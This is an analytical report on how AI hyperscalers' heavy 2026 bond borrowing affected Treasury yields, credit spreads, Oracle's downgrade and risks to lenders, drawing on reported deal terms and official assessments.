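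Short-term yields also rose more than long-term ones, which is hard to square with AI bonds as the main cause.

| Treasury yield | June | December 1 | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 4.20% | 4.77% | 0.57 |
| 10-year | 4.49% | 4.98% | 0.49 |

The hyperscalers mostly borrow for much longer than two years, so if their bonds were driving buyers away from Treasuries, the 10-year yield should have risen more than the 2-year. It did not, which fits expectations of higher Fed rates much better. Government yields in other rich countries also rose mostly in line with US yields between June and July, which suggests shared causes, such as oil prices.

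Oil prices and inflation pushed yields up mainly because investors expected the Fed to keep rates higher for longer to prevent lasting inflation. The 10-year yield had already risen by about 50 basis points between the start of the war and the June meeting. Investors' long-run inflation expectations stayed near 2% through September, so the rise in yields wasn't due to expectations of a decade of high inflation.

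Government deficits explain the level of yields better than they explain the rise after June. The federal deficit was about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025, more than three times the AI borrowing Morgan Stanley forecast for 2026. But a deficit of that size was not new, and investors already knew about it when the 10-year yield was 4.5%.

Chris Della Fave of the advisory firm Post Oak Group told AFP that AI debt, which he put at 25% of all corporate bond sales, would keep yields from falling much even if the war and oil prices calmed down. The 10-year yield then fell by 35 basis points between September 30 and October 30, although AI companies were still borrowing and Warsh said that energy prices had risen again in recent weeks (Federal Reserve, 2026). The yield was still about half a point above its June level, so Della Fave may still be partly right.

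AI spending probably affects government yields more through inflation than through competition for lenders. In June many Fed officials expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of technology products and electricity. In July several thought the effect on consumer prices was limited to a few categories, while several others thought AI investment was already raising prices more broadly, or soon would. Some expected AI to lower costs by making workers more productive, but not quickly. By the October meeting, officials were warning that AI investment was fueling inflation, according to ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026). This pressure on rates would exist even if the hyperscalers had never borrowed, because a data center adds to demand for chips, power and electricians however its owner pays for it.

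## July to September 2026: buyers demand higher yields

On July 7, Amazon offered $25 billion of bonds and found much less demand than in March. Orders peaked near $62 billion, but investors withdrew about a third of them as the banks lowered the spread. That left about $41 billion, 1.6 times the amount on sale, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026).

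Murugaboopathy compares this 1.6 with a cover ratio of 3.4 for Amazon's dollar bonds in March. The comparison overstates the fall, because the March ratio seems to come from the order book at its peak and the July ratio from the end of the sale. The peak ratio fell from 3.4 in March to 2.5 in July. That was still weak, since US investment-grade sales had averaged about four in 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026). Amazon's order book had also shrunk by about half during its November 2025 sale, when bankers told 9fin that the flood of new bonds was letting investors be more selective.

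In July, the banks first offered Amazon's 40-year bond at a spread of about 145 basis points, then cut it to about 125. The opening spread was the same as the one listed for March in Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) files to sell corporate debt*. Amazon had paid a spread of 85 basis points for the same maturity in November. The increase, in less than eight months, added about $4 million a year to the cost of borrowing $1 billion for 40 years, not counting any change in government yields.

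Amazon paid a new-issue concession of 18 to 21 basis points on its longest bonds, according to Bank of America research cited by Gerut (2026) in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*. Spreads on hyperscalers' existing bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day. The investment adviser Sage Advisory told Murugaboopathy that the sale widened the spread on a 30-year Amazon bond from earlier in the year by about 20 basis points. Widening by that much cuts the price of a bond that long by roughly 2.7%, so a holder of $10 million of it lost about $270,000.

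Amazon told its banks that the sale completed its dollar funding for 2026, so investors had less reason to fear another soon. Bank of America called the sale a "surprise" and said investors were pushing back, though it didn't consider the pushback very serious yet.

Later in July, Alphabet raised its spending forecast to as much as $205 billion, and technology bonds sold off. A firm linked to the asset manager BlackRock then sold $12.5 billion of bonds for a Meta data center in Texas. Early demand was so weak that the banks sold the bonds at the opening spread, which rarely happens with investment-grade debt, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

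### What Reuters found in the bond data

Murugaboopathy's July 29 analysis for Reuters uses LSEG data to compare the spreads and concessions on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in 2026 with those in 2025. It also covers how the 2026 bonds had traded since their sale.

| Maturity | Median spread, 2025 (basis points) | Median spread, 2026 (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 30 | 40 |
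| 5 to 7 years | 50 | 60 |
| More than 20 years | 108.5 | 118 |

An extra 10 basis points on $25 billion of bonds costs $25 million a year, which is very little for these companies. But the 2026 medians mix bonds from February, when demand was strong, with bonds from July, so they probably understate how expensive borrowing had become by the summer. They also mix Oracle with much safer companies, so a change in which companies were borrowing could raise or lower the medians.

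The DESK's *Amazon issues bumper debt offering* (2026) reports a sharper increase for Amazon alone. The weighted average spread on its debt doubled in a year, from 38.1 to 76.8 basis points. Some of the increase is due to longer maturities. Amazon had added about $90 billion of debt, much of it in bonds of 20 years or more, which pay higher spreads even when lenders aren't worried about the borrower.

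The median concession in the Reuters analysis rose from 2.25 basis points to 12, with the latest figure based on an Amazon sale. The median covers so few deals that the next one could easily change it. Twelve basis points is also within the usual range for investment-grade companies. It looks high mainly because concessions had almost vanished in 2025 and other companies were still paying only about 3 basis points in the first half of 2026.

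The analysis also found that 78 of 91 hyperscaler bonds sold in 2026 had higher yields on July 28 than at issue, with a median increase of about 22 basis points. This is weak evidence that lenders had lost confidence in the companies, because Treasury yields rose by 25 to 30 basis points in the six weeks before the end of July alone. Most of these bonds would have lost value even if their spreads had stayed the same.

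Apollo's cover ratios are better evidence of weaker demand for hyperscaler bonds. According to Slok, the ratio for these bonds fell from nearly five in February to below two in July, while the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point, as Ma reports, so investors had plainly not lost interest in bonds in general. But Apollo's figures may exaggerate the fall in the same way as the Amazon comparison, by comparing peak orders in February with final orders in July. The July figure must come from final orders, because Amazon's was the only hyperscaler sale that month when Slok wrote, and its peak ratio was 2.5. The February figure may reflect peak orders, since Oracle's sale that month reached a reported peak of 5.2.

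### Alphabet's $25 billion sale in August

Alphabet offered bonds in 10 parts on August 6, two weeks after the spending forecast that had upset investors and its first report of negative free cash flow. The maturities ranged from 2 to 40 years, and the opening spreads were as much as 40 basis points above those on its existing bonds. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told Bloomberg that such deals needed higher concessions because investors' appetite was softening, according to Advisor Perspectives.

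Orders for Alphabet's August bond sale peaked at about $115 billion, 4.6 times the amount sold, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026). That ratio was higher than Amazon's peak in March. The banks cut the spread on the 40-year bond from 155 basis points to 130. In February, they had cut the spread on an Alphabet 40-year bond by the same amount, from 120 to 95. Buyers came back in August, but both the initial and final spreads were 35 basis points higher than in February.

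The two 40-year bonds also show roughly how much of the increase in yield came from wider spreads and how much from higher government yields, since the company and the maturity are the same. The DESK's *Alphabet leads August issuance race* (2026) gives the August coupon, and subtracting the spread from the coupon leaves the government yield.

| Alphabet's 40-year dollar bond | February 2026 | August 2026 | Increase (percentage points) |
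|---|---|---|---|
| Government yield (implied) | 4.80% | 5.20% | 0.40 |
| Spread | 0.95% | 1.30% | 0.35 |
| Coupon | 5.75% | 6.50% | 0.75 |

Alphabet raised $2.5 billion from the August bond, so it pays about $19 million a year more than it would have at February's rate. About $10 million of that comes from higher government yields, which raised rates for every borrower, and about $9 million from the wider spread, which was specific to Alphabet and similar companies.

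The economist Ed Yardeni instead argued that the market had adjusted mainly through higher Treasury yields, because corporate borrowing costs had barely risen relative to them, according to Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026). Spreads did stay extremely tight for companies in general, but Alphabet's wider spread made up nearly half of the increase in its yield. If AI bonds drew buyers away from Treasuries, the "reverse crowding" described in Ma (2026), *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, then AI borrowing also caused some of the 0.40-point rise in Treasury yields, though probably a small part.

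Alphabet told its dealers that it now planned to sell bonds in the United States twice a year, which gives fund managers time to make room for them.

The recovery lasted into September, at least outside the dollar market. Alphabet raised 5.5 billion Australian dollars on August 19, with orders of more than three times that, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet Raises $3.9B in First Australian Bond Sale as AI Spending Surges* (2026). In September Amazon sold £4.25 billion of bonds, its first in sterling. Orders slipped from around £12 billion to £10.65 billion as the banks lowered the yield on offer, according to a lead manager cited by Euronext. Final orders were 2.5 times the amount sold, well above the 1.6 times in July. According to BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026), the hyperscalers' use of other currencies suggests that saturation was growing and that the companies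 knew investors could absorb only so many long-term bonds.

### Oracle, one step above junk

Oracle had no such recovery. On July 9, S&P lowered the company's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating and one step above junk.

S&P admitted that it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest, according to PPC Land (2026). It had expected capital spending of $60 billion in the fiscal year to May 2027, but Oracle planned $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P therefore raised its forecast for that year's free cash flow deficit from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion, after counting customers' advance payments. The deficit had been almost $24 billion the year before.

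OpenAI accounted for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion of signed orders. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle might be unable to get out of its data center leases, or might have to find new tenants on worse terms. S&P thought Oracle would do worse than the other hyperscalers in a slump because it had less use of its own for the computing power.

Even if Oracle's customers pay in full, they may leave before its leases end. Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts run for up to five, S&P analyst Andrew Chang said in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. If Oracle rents a building for $1 billion a year for 15 years and its customer signs for five, Oracle has to find someone to cover the remaining $10 billion of rent.

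#### How much debt Oracle has

Reports from the summer give several totals for Oracle's debt, and most of the differences come from what they count.

| $ billion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 117 | Oracle's bonds in the Bloomberg US Corporate Bond Index |
| 123.5 | Debt reported in May, probably from an earlier balance sheet |
| 129.5 | All debt in Oracle's accounts for the year to May 31 |
| About 390 | The same debt plus $260 billion of leases not yet begun |

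The $117 billion figure, from The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, leaves out bank loans and bonds that don't meet the index's rules, such as those close to maturity. The best figure for what Oracle owed is $129.5 billion. The $390 billion figure is useful as a warning, but it adds up many years of future rent without discounting it.

S&P cannot have counted all of the $260 billion in its main debt ratio for Oracle, although PPC Land writes that S&P includes it in its own calculation of the company's debt. In May, Chang put Oracle's debt at 3.6 times its yearly earnings (EBITDA), while Oracle's reported debt alone was about 4.3 times. Adding the full $260 billion would have raised the ratio to about 13.

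Chang expected S&P's ratio to peak at 4.4 over the next two fiscal years, and said S&P could lower the rating again if the ratio stayed above 4.5. If Oracle's debt matched the forecast but its earnings were just over 2% lower than forecast, the ratio would reach 4.5. S&P could also lower the rating if it no longer expected Oracle to have positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029, or if it became more pessimistic about the AI industry.

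S&P gave the new rating a stable outlook partly because Oracle had asked customers to pay in advance or bring their own hardware, arrangements worth $75 billion in its large AI contracts. Oracle was also selling $20 billion of shares, and S&P expected it to sell more if its rating came under pressure.

#### What another downgrade would mean

Oracle's bonds would stay in the main investment-grade index even if S&P cut the company's rating one more step. The index, run by Bloomberg, uses the middle rating of the three big agencies, so two of them would have to lower Oracle to junk before its bonds dropped out. In August, Moody's rated Oracle Baa2 and Fitch rated it BBB, both one step above S&P's rating. But Moody's had a negative outlook on Oracle, and Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, thought the company might have two ratings at the bottom of investment grade by the end of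 the year. Tyler considered a fall to junk a medium-term risk rather than an immediate one.

If the bonds lost their investment-grade rating, funds that track the index would have to sell them at the next monthly update. Some other funds can own only investment-grade bonds, and their rules may require them to sell at once or allow the manager some time. Insurers can usually keep the bonds but have to hold more capital against them.

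High-yield funds would be the natural buyers, but many of them limit how much they lend to one company, and $117 billion of bonds would equal close to 8% of the roughly $1.5 trillion US high-yield market. The price would probably have to fall a long way to attract enough buyers. Investors who expect this have a reason to sell early, which can raise Oracle's yields well before any downgrade.

Oracle would also face higher direct costs. The interest rate on a $10 billion credit line and the funding of the $14 billion Michigan data center both depend on its rating, according to Ranganathan. Utilities also care about its credit. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reports that, weeks before the downgrade, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators.

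#### The price of insuring Oracle's debt

Credit default swaps on Oracle cost about 30 basis points a year in mid-2025 and 150 by June 2026, according to a Reuters report summarized in Traders Union's *AI debt boom lifts long-term U.S. Treasury yields*. By early August the price had reached 215, an 18-year high, compared with about 80 for the other hyperscalers.

If 215 basis points were a fair price for insuring Oracle's debt, and lenders recovered 40% of their money in a default, the risk of default would be about 3.6% a year, or 10% over three years. In S&P's historical statistics, that is closer to a company rated B than to one rated BBB. But the same calculation for the other hyperscalers, at 80 basis points, gives almost 4% over three years, which is implausibly high for Alphabet or Amazon. Prices overstate the risk for all of these companies because sellers of the insurance want to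 earn a profit and banks with large loans to the companies have to buy it. The wide gap between Oracle and the others is more informative.

Oracle's 10-year bonds yielded about 6.5% after the downgrade, and by August 4 its bonds were yielding 7% to 8%. Ranganathan puts yields for Alphabet and Amazon at 2.5% to 3.5%, which can't be right for new dollar bonds, since Alphabet paid 5.45% to borrow for 10 years that same week. Oracle's yields were therefore about two percentage points higher than Alphabet's.

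### Too many bonds, or doubts about AI?

By September, bond buyers were demanding wider spreads from hyperscalers than from other investment-grade companies, and European Central Bank staff had found the same pattern in euro-denominated bonds. Neil Sutherland, head of US fixed income at the asset manager Schroders, told CTV News that the "indigestion" was showing up particularly in technology spreads.

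This could mean that buyers doubted AI would earn back its cost, or that they already owned enough of these companies' debt. The split between AI and other companies doesn't show which explanation is right, because it would be expected under either one. A fund that has reached its limit on Amazon's debt can still buy a food company's bonds.

The timing of the changes in spreads is more helpful. If supply is the problem, spreads should widen when a company sells bonds and recover once investors have absorbed them. Sage Advisory described this pattern after each very large sale. Hyperscalers' spreads widened on July 7, when the news was a bond sale rather than a disappointing result from an AI product. JPMorgan's strategists also blamed the accelerating pace of borrowing.

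Fund managers remained comfortable with the credit of Amazon and Alphabet but wanted higher yields because of the volume of bonds, CTV News reports. Moody's still considered most of the companies' finances very strong, although it saw their balance sheets changing, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). The supply of bonds was unlikely to ease soon. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative combined free cash flow for the five companies and SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027.

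The cause of the selloff in late July is harder to identify. Alphabet's higher spending forecast meant that investors could expect more bonds, but also that more money would depend on AI's success. Earlier that month, the Chinese developer Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a cheaper model that it said outperformed American ones. Chip shares fell sharply on fears that AI companies would earn less and spend less. Lower spending would mean fewer new bonds, so if hyperscalers' spreads widen on such news, an increase in supply cannot be the reason.

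Oracle is the clearest case of investors doubting the borrower. It had sold no large dollar bonds since February, yet its yields rose far more than those of Amazon, which kept selling. Investors expected Oracle to borrow again, but its share price had also halved since June. Colby Stilson, who runs fixed income at Brown Advisory, was wary of relying on future revenue from customers that were risky or had no positive free cash flow. For Amazon and Alphabet, an oversupply of bonds explains most of the rise in yields between July and September.

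Microsoft is the best test of whether lenders doubted AI itself or were only being offered too many bonds, because it was spending about as much on AI as the others but had sold no bonds that year. If lenders doubted AI, spreads on Microsoft's existing bonds should have widened about as much as Amazon's. If the problem was too many bonds, Microsoft's spreads should have widened less, at least until it started borrowing too.

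## October to December 2026: Microsoft borrows and regulators warn

On October 29 Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first US sale of investment-grade bonds in more than nine years, according to *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026). dpa-AFX's *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced the sale itself. Brill still wrote in Fortune on November 30 that Microsoft was the only major hyperscaler that had issued no debt that year. Brill's totals also omit the bonds that Oracle and Meta sold in early November, so they probably stop before October 29.

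### Microsoft's terms

Microsoft sold the bonds in 10 parts. The coupons were 5.20% on the 5-year bond, 5.55% on the 10-year and 6.25% on the 30-year, at spreads of 45, 65 and 95 basis points (Atkins, *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*, 2026). Orders reached $115 billion, 4.6 times the amount sold (Söderlund, *Storslam för Microsoft*, 2026), which allowed the banks to cut the spread on the 40-year bond from 135 to 105 basis points. The opening spread had matched those on similar Alphabet and Amazon bonds (InternetUA, *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій*, 2026), so Microsoft ended up paying about 30 basis points less than those companies.

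Microsoft and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson are the only US companies with the top rating, AAA, from both Moody's and S&P. Brett Kozlowski, a portfolio manager at GW&K, said strong demand was predictable because long-term AAA bonds are rare and these yielded more than 6%. Microsoft's long absence from the bond market also helped demand, because funds near their limits on other hyperscalers' debt still had room for Microsoft's.

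Even so, Microsoft seems to have paid a sizable concession. One of its older bonds, due in 2057, traded that week at a spread of 74 basis points, 21 less than the new 30-year bond. The two aren't perfectly comparable, because the older bond's coupon is only 4.5% and it trades far below face value.

The old bond's spread had widened by about 15 basis points since the start of October, even though Microsoft had not sold a dollar bond since 2017. That could mean lenders doubted AI itself rather than simply having too many bonds to choose from, but the spread was measured in the week of the new sale, when investors had a reason to sell old Microsoft bonds to make room for new ones. The size of the spread is better evidence, and it suggests that lenders had not turned against AI spending in general. Microsoft planned to spend about $170 billion in 2026, more than Meta, yet five days later Meta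 had to pay a spread more than twice as wide for the same 30 years.

### Why Microsoft borrowed after holding out

Microsoft expected its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027, so it didn't need the money to pay for the current year's data centers. At the pace of its latest quarter, $25 billion covers about seven weeks of capital spending. Amy Hood, its finance chief, had told investors the day before that the company would seek more funding "when we believe it is attractive to do so", to preserve its cash flow and flexibility. Microsoft's formal statement, quoted in 金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)终于动用债券市场* (2026), lists capital spending, share buybacks, acquisitions and debt repayment among the possible uses.

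Microsoft has to repay $4 billion of 10-year notes in February 2027. It issued them in 2017 with a 3.3% coupon, and replacing them with new 10-year bonds at 5.55% would cost an extra $90 million a year in interest. Microsoft's spread over government bonds is lower than in 2017, at 65 basis points instead of 85, but the government yield has doubled from about 2.45% to 4.90%.

Kozlowski called the timing opportunistic, which is fair as far as the spread goes. No hyperscaler had sold dollar bonds since Alphabet in early August, and Microsoft had just reported strong results. Microsoft also sold its bonds before Oracle, Alphabet and Meta, which all followed within the next week.

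### Oracle, Alphabet and Meta

On November 2 Oracle set out to raise $20 billion, half from bonds and half from shares. The five bonds are due between 2029 and 2046, with coupons from 7.000% to 8.650%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). Interest on them comes to about $777 million a year, an average rate of 7.8%. Oracle pays $963 million a year, or about 5.35%, on the $18 billion it borrowed 14 months earlier, in September 2025. The rate rose even though the new bonds are mostly shorter-term. The new shares sold for $116, 11.2% below the previous Friday's closing price.

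Days earlier, Oracle had promised to raise no more than $20 billion in new money from the capital markets during its fiscal 2027–30 investment period, not counting a share sale it had already completed. It has now raised the full $20 billion. The promise should reassure lenders, but Oracle had said in February that it planned only one investment-grade bond sale in 2026, and this was its second.

Alphabet sold €6 billion of bonds on the same day and received orders for more than €17 billion (Kitson, *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow*, 2026). It then sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars, at yields of 2.5% to 5.2% (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales*, 2026), and C$6 billion of bonds in Canada (Reuters, *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering*, 2026). It had already made the two US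 bond sales it had planned for that year.

Meta sold $15 billion of dollar bonds on November 3, paying 5.85% on the notes due in 2031 and 6.25% on those due in 2033, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). The longest part, due in 2056, had a spread of 220 basis points, nearly 90 more than in April, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). Meta's 30-year bonds had a spread of 98 basis points in October 2025. Orders were 3.9 times the amount sold, compared with 3.8 times in April, but Meta had to pay much more to attract that demand.

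Meta's first euro bonds, sold the next day, drew €53 billion of orders for €9 billion of debt. The previous record for orders in a European corporate bond sale was €31 billion, set by the brewer AB InBev in 2016, according to 정 (2026), in *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달*. Meta offered a wider spread than Alphabet, which helps explain why its ratio of orders to debt sold was twice as high. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* that the bonds, which pay up to 6.4%, cost Meta about €479 million a year.

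| Sale | Date | Amount (billion) | Reported orders (billion) | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, dollars | October 29 | $25 | $115 | 4.6 |
| Oracle, dollars | November 2 | $10 | – | – |
| Alphabet, euros | November 2 | €6 | Over €17 | 2.8 |
| Meta, dollars | November 3 | $15 | $58 | 3.9 |
| Meta, euros | November 4 | €9 | €53 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet, Hong Kong and Singapore dollars | November 12 | – | About $5 (early orders) | – |
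| Alphabet, Canadian dollars | By November 20 | C$6 | – | – |

Atkins puts the five companies' US bond sales for the year at $182 billion after Microsoft's sale, and Oracle and Meta then raised that to $207 billion. Bonds in other currencies add roughly $93 billion, not counting those in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. The combined total of about $300 billion is well above the $250 billion Goldman Sachs forecast in July, although the companies borrowed somewhat more slowly after early June than before.

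### Three bonds due in 2046

Microsoft, Meta and Oracle each sold notes due in 2046 within six days of one another, with reported coupons of 6.15%, 7.35% and 8.65%. The sales were so close together that changes in government yields explain little of the difference. The spreads below assume a 20-year Treasury yield of 5.3%, about the same as the 30-year yield implied by Microsoft's pricing.

| Notes due in 2046 | Coupon | S&P and Moody's ratings | Approximate spread (percentage points) | Interest per $1 billion |
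|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.15% | AAA, Aaa | 0.85 | $61.5 million a year |
| Meta | 7.35% | AA-, Aa3 | 2.05 | $73.5 million a year |
| Oracle | 8.65% | BBB-, Baa2 | 3.35 | $86.5 million a year |

Oracle's banks first offered its longest notes at a spread of about 3.6 percentage points, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026), so they seem to have cut the spread by about a quarter of a point.

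The three companies' coupons rise as their credit ratings fall, but not in proportion. Meta is three steps below Microsoft on S&P's scale and six above Oracle, yet its coupon is 1.2 percentage points higher than Microsoft's and 1.3 points lower than Oracle's.

Meta's spread is also far too wide to reflect default risk alone. By the calculation used for Oracle's credit default swaps, a spread of 2.05 points implies a default risk of about 10% over three years, more than ten times the historical rate even for companies rated BBB. Moody's expected Meta to keep more cash than debt.

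Most of the spread must therefore pay lenders for something else. They may expect Meta to keep selling bonds, which would lower the price of the ones they own. They may also expect its rating to fall. S&P had just changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative because AI spending could weaken Meta's cash flow. Meta was planning to raise as much as $97.5 billion by selling shares, which protects bondholders but shows how much money it expects to need.

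The cost of insuring the companies' debt differed in the same way. By the end of October, credit default swaps cost 116 basis points a year for Meta and about 275 for Oracle, whose swaps had cost 215 in early August. Jack Janasiewicz, a portfolio manager at Natixis, told Bloomberg that credit markets were open, but not to everyone, and were sorting winners from losers.

In an early November credit note, Goldman Sachs counted $67 billion of bonds in five deals since October 29 and expected spreads to widen. Spreads across the whole market barely widened. At the end of November, Brill put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s of basis points and said the heavy supply had not affected the broader market. But hyperscalers make up only about 5% of the index, so a rise of 50 basis points in their spreads would lift the average by 2.5. Goldman could therefore have been right about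 AI companies' bonds even though the average barely widened. Brill expected bonds to get cheaper as more companies competed for the same investors' money.

### The fall in technology shares

On November 5, the day after Meta's euro bonds drew record orders, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. It fell again on December 4, to 24,187, according to Xinhua.

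According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors' reasons for the November fall included worries about what AI spending would earn, whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction, and how companies would finance AI, including their use of debt.

Shareholders seem to have minded the cash deficits more than the bonds. Azhar reports that they sold Meta's shares after its first cash deficit in more than a decade, and sold Alphabet's after it reported a $9.07 billion deficit. Microsoft's shares fell only about 1.2% on the afternoon of its bond sale. Borrowing mattered more at Oracle, which had to sell new shares at a discount alongside its bonds.

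Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported, although chip makers such as Nvidia had little need to borrow. Their sales depend on the hyperscalers' spending, so their shareholders lose money if expensive debt leads Oracle or Meta to order fewer chips. The hyperscalers' borrowing costs may therefore have contributed to the fall, but so may other doubts about how long the spending could last.

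Lenders lost far less. Spreads on Microsoft's new bonds widened by 2 or 3 basis points the next day, after disappointing news from Amazon and the chip maker Intel. On a 30-year bond with a duration of about 13, that is a loss of roughly 0.3% to 0.4%.

### The official assessments

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 13 put outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion. The Fed judged that the companies could probably absorb losses, but that they were more exposed than their balance sheets show. Microsoft, for example, can easily pay the rent on data centers it has not yet moved into, but most of what it has promised to pay is not bond debt.

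The Bank of England was more worried about the links between borrowers and lenders. In a late November report, it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). It expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, in line with the total above, and thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures after the autumn fall.

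Complex, circular and opaque financing can each spread losses in a different way. Complex financing puts several companies between a tenant and the people whose savings pay for the building, so one failure can break several contracts. Circular financing, such as a cloud company's stake in its own customer, can cause two losses at once. When financing is opaque, investors cannot tell which funds own the bad loans and may pull their money out of healthy funds too.

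In late September the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had warned that "the risk of a sharper correction persists", especially if doubts about AI's progress or adoption lowered expected profits, according to The Straits Times. The Nasdaq's fall came about six weeks later, but AI borrowers kept selling bonds afterwards, so the correction had not yet led to a shortage of credit.

### How weak demand for AI could reach lenders

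Insurers and pension funds own many of the hyperscalers' long bonds, and insurers and private credit funds own much of the debt of the separate companies that build data centers. Banks finance construction, provide credit lines and lend to the private credit funds. EconoTimes reported that the Fed found nearly $1 trillion of AI exposure at banks, almost as much as all the public debt in the Fed's count.

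Suppose businesses decide that AI is worth less than they had hoped, and AI developers' sales fall short. The developers then spend less on computing, and a specialist cloud company's annual revenue falls from $10 billion to $7 billion. The company still pays $6 billion for rent, power and staff, because most of its leases are fixed, and $2 billion in interest. Its $2 billion surplus becomes a $1 billion shortfall.

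The company can't sell new bonds at an interest rate it can afford, so it borrows the missing $1 billion under a credit line that a bank agreed to when conditions were better. The bank must lend if the company still meets the terms, so its exposure grows just as the borrower gets weaker. If demand has not recovered when the credit line runs out, the company defaults. Its lenders can seize its chips but can't sell them for much, because other cloud companies have spare chips too.

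The data center's owner then loses its rent and can't sell bonds to repay the bank that financed construction. The bank has to keep the loan, so it can lend less to others. Companies with no connection to AI may find it harder to borrow as a result.

The effect on the other lenders depends on how much of their own money backs their investments. In this invented example, borrowers never repay a fifth of the value of the AI-related debt each lender holds. The pension fund's members bear its gains and losses.

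| $ billion | Pension fund | Insurer | Private credit fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total investments | 10 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Money that absorbs losses | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| AI-related debt | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Loss | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Loss as share of the money that absorbs it | 1% | 12.5% | 6% |

The pension fund and the insurer both have 5% of their investments in AI-related debt. The insurer would be hurt much more because it owes $92 billion to its customers. It would probably survive, but might sell other bonds or stop buying new ones to rebuild its capital. If prices fell but borrowers kept paying, the insurer could usually avoid the loss by holding the bonds until they matured.

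The private credit fund borrowed $1.5 billion from a bank, and its investors would absorb the first $3 billion of any losses before the bank lost anything. Banks are therefore more likely to lose money on direct construction loans than on loans to funds. The fund could still cause problems for others if its investors ask for their money back, because it may have to sell good loans to pay them.

Mark Malek of Siebert Financial told AFP that trouble with Oracle's debt "could trigger contagion" across AI finance. Oracle is a plausible starting point for it because bond funds, PIMCO and several banks depend on the company, through its own bonds or through the rent it pays for data centers in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. Malek thought even a moderate slowdown in construction could shock the markets.

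### The case that strong borrowers would contain the losses

The chain above starts with a weak company, but strong companies sold most of the hyperscalers' bonds. Oracle sold $35 billion of the roughly $300 billion issued in 2026. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta sold the other 88%, and they could keep paying interest from their older businesses even if AI earned less than expected.

The companies could also stop borrowing and spend less. They plan to spend around $730 billion in 2026. Halving that would save about $365 billion a year, more than the $265 billion they raised from bonds.

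Their leases also protect other lenders. Microsoft's unrecorded rent commitments concern the Fed, but they also give a data center's lenders a promise of income from an AAA-rated company. A bank that lends to a data center leased by Microsoft can expect repayment even if half the chips in the building are idle. Brill also sees lenders asking for faster repayment, finished buildings and stronger leases, which should reduce losses on the newest loans.

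This is a convincing reason to expect the strongest companies' bonds to survive a slump. But chip makers, builders and power equipment suppliers would lose the $365 billion that the four companies would save, and some of those suppliers have borrowed too. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave would also lose business as Meta and Microsoft filled their own data centers first and let outside contracts expire.

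How far losses spread would therefore depend partly on how long those contracts last. A hyperscaler's commitment protects a lender for 15 years under a 15-year lease, but for only five years if the borrower is a cloud company with a five-year contract.
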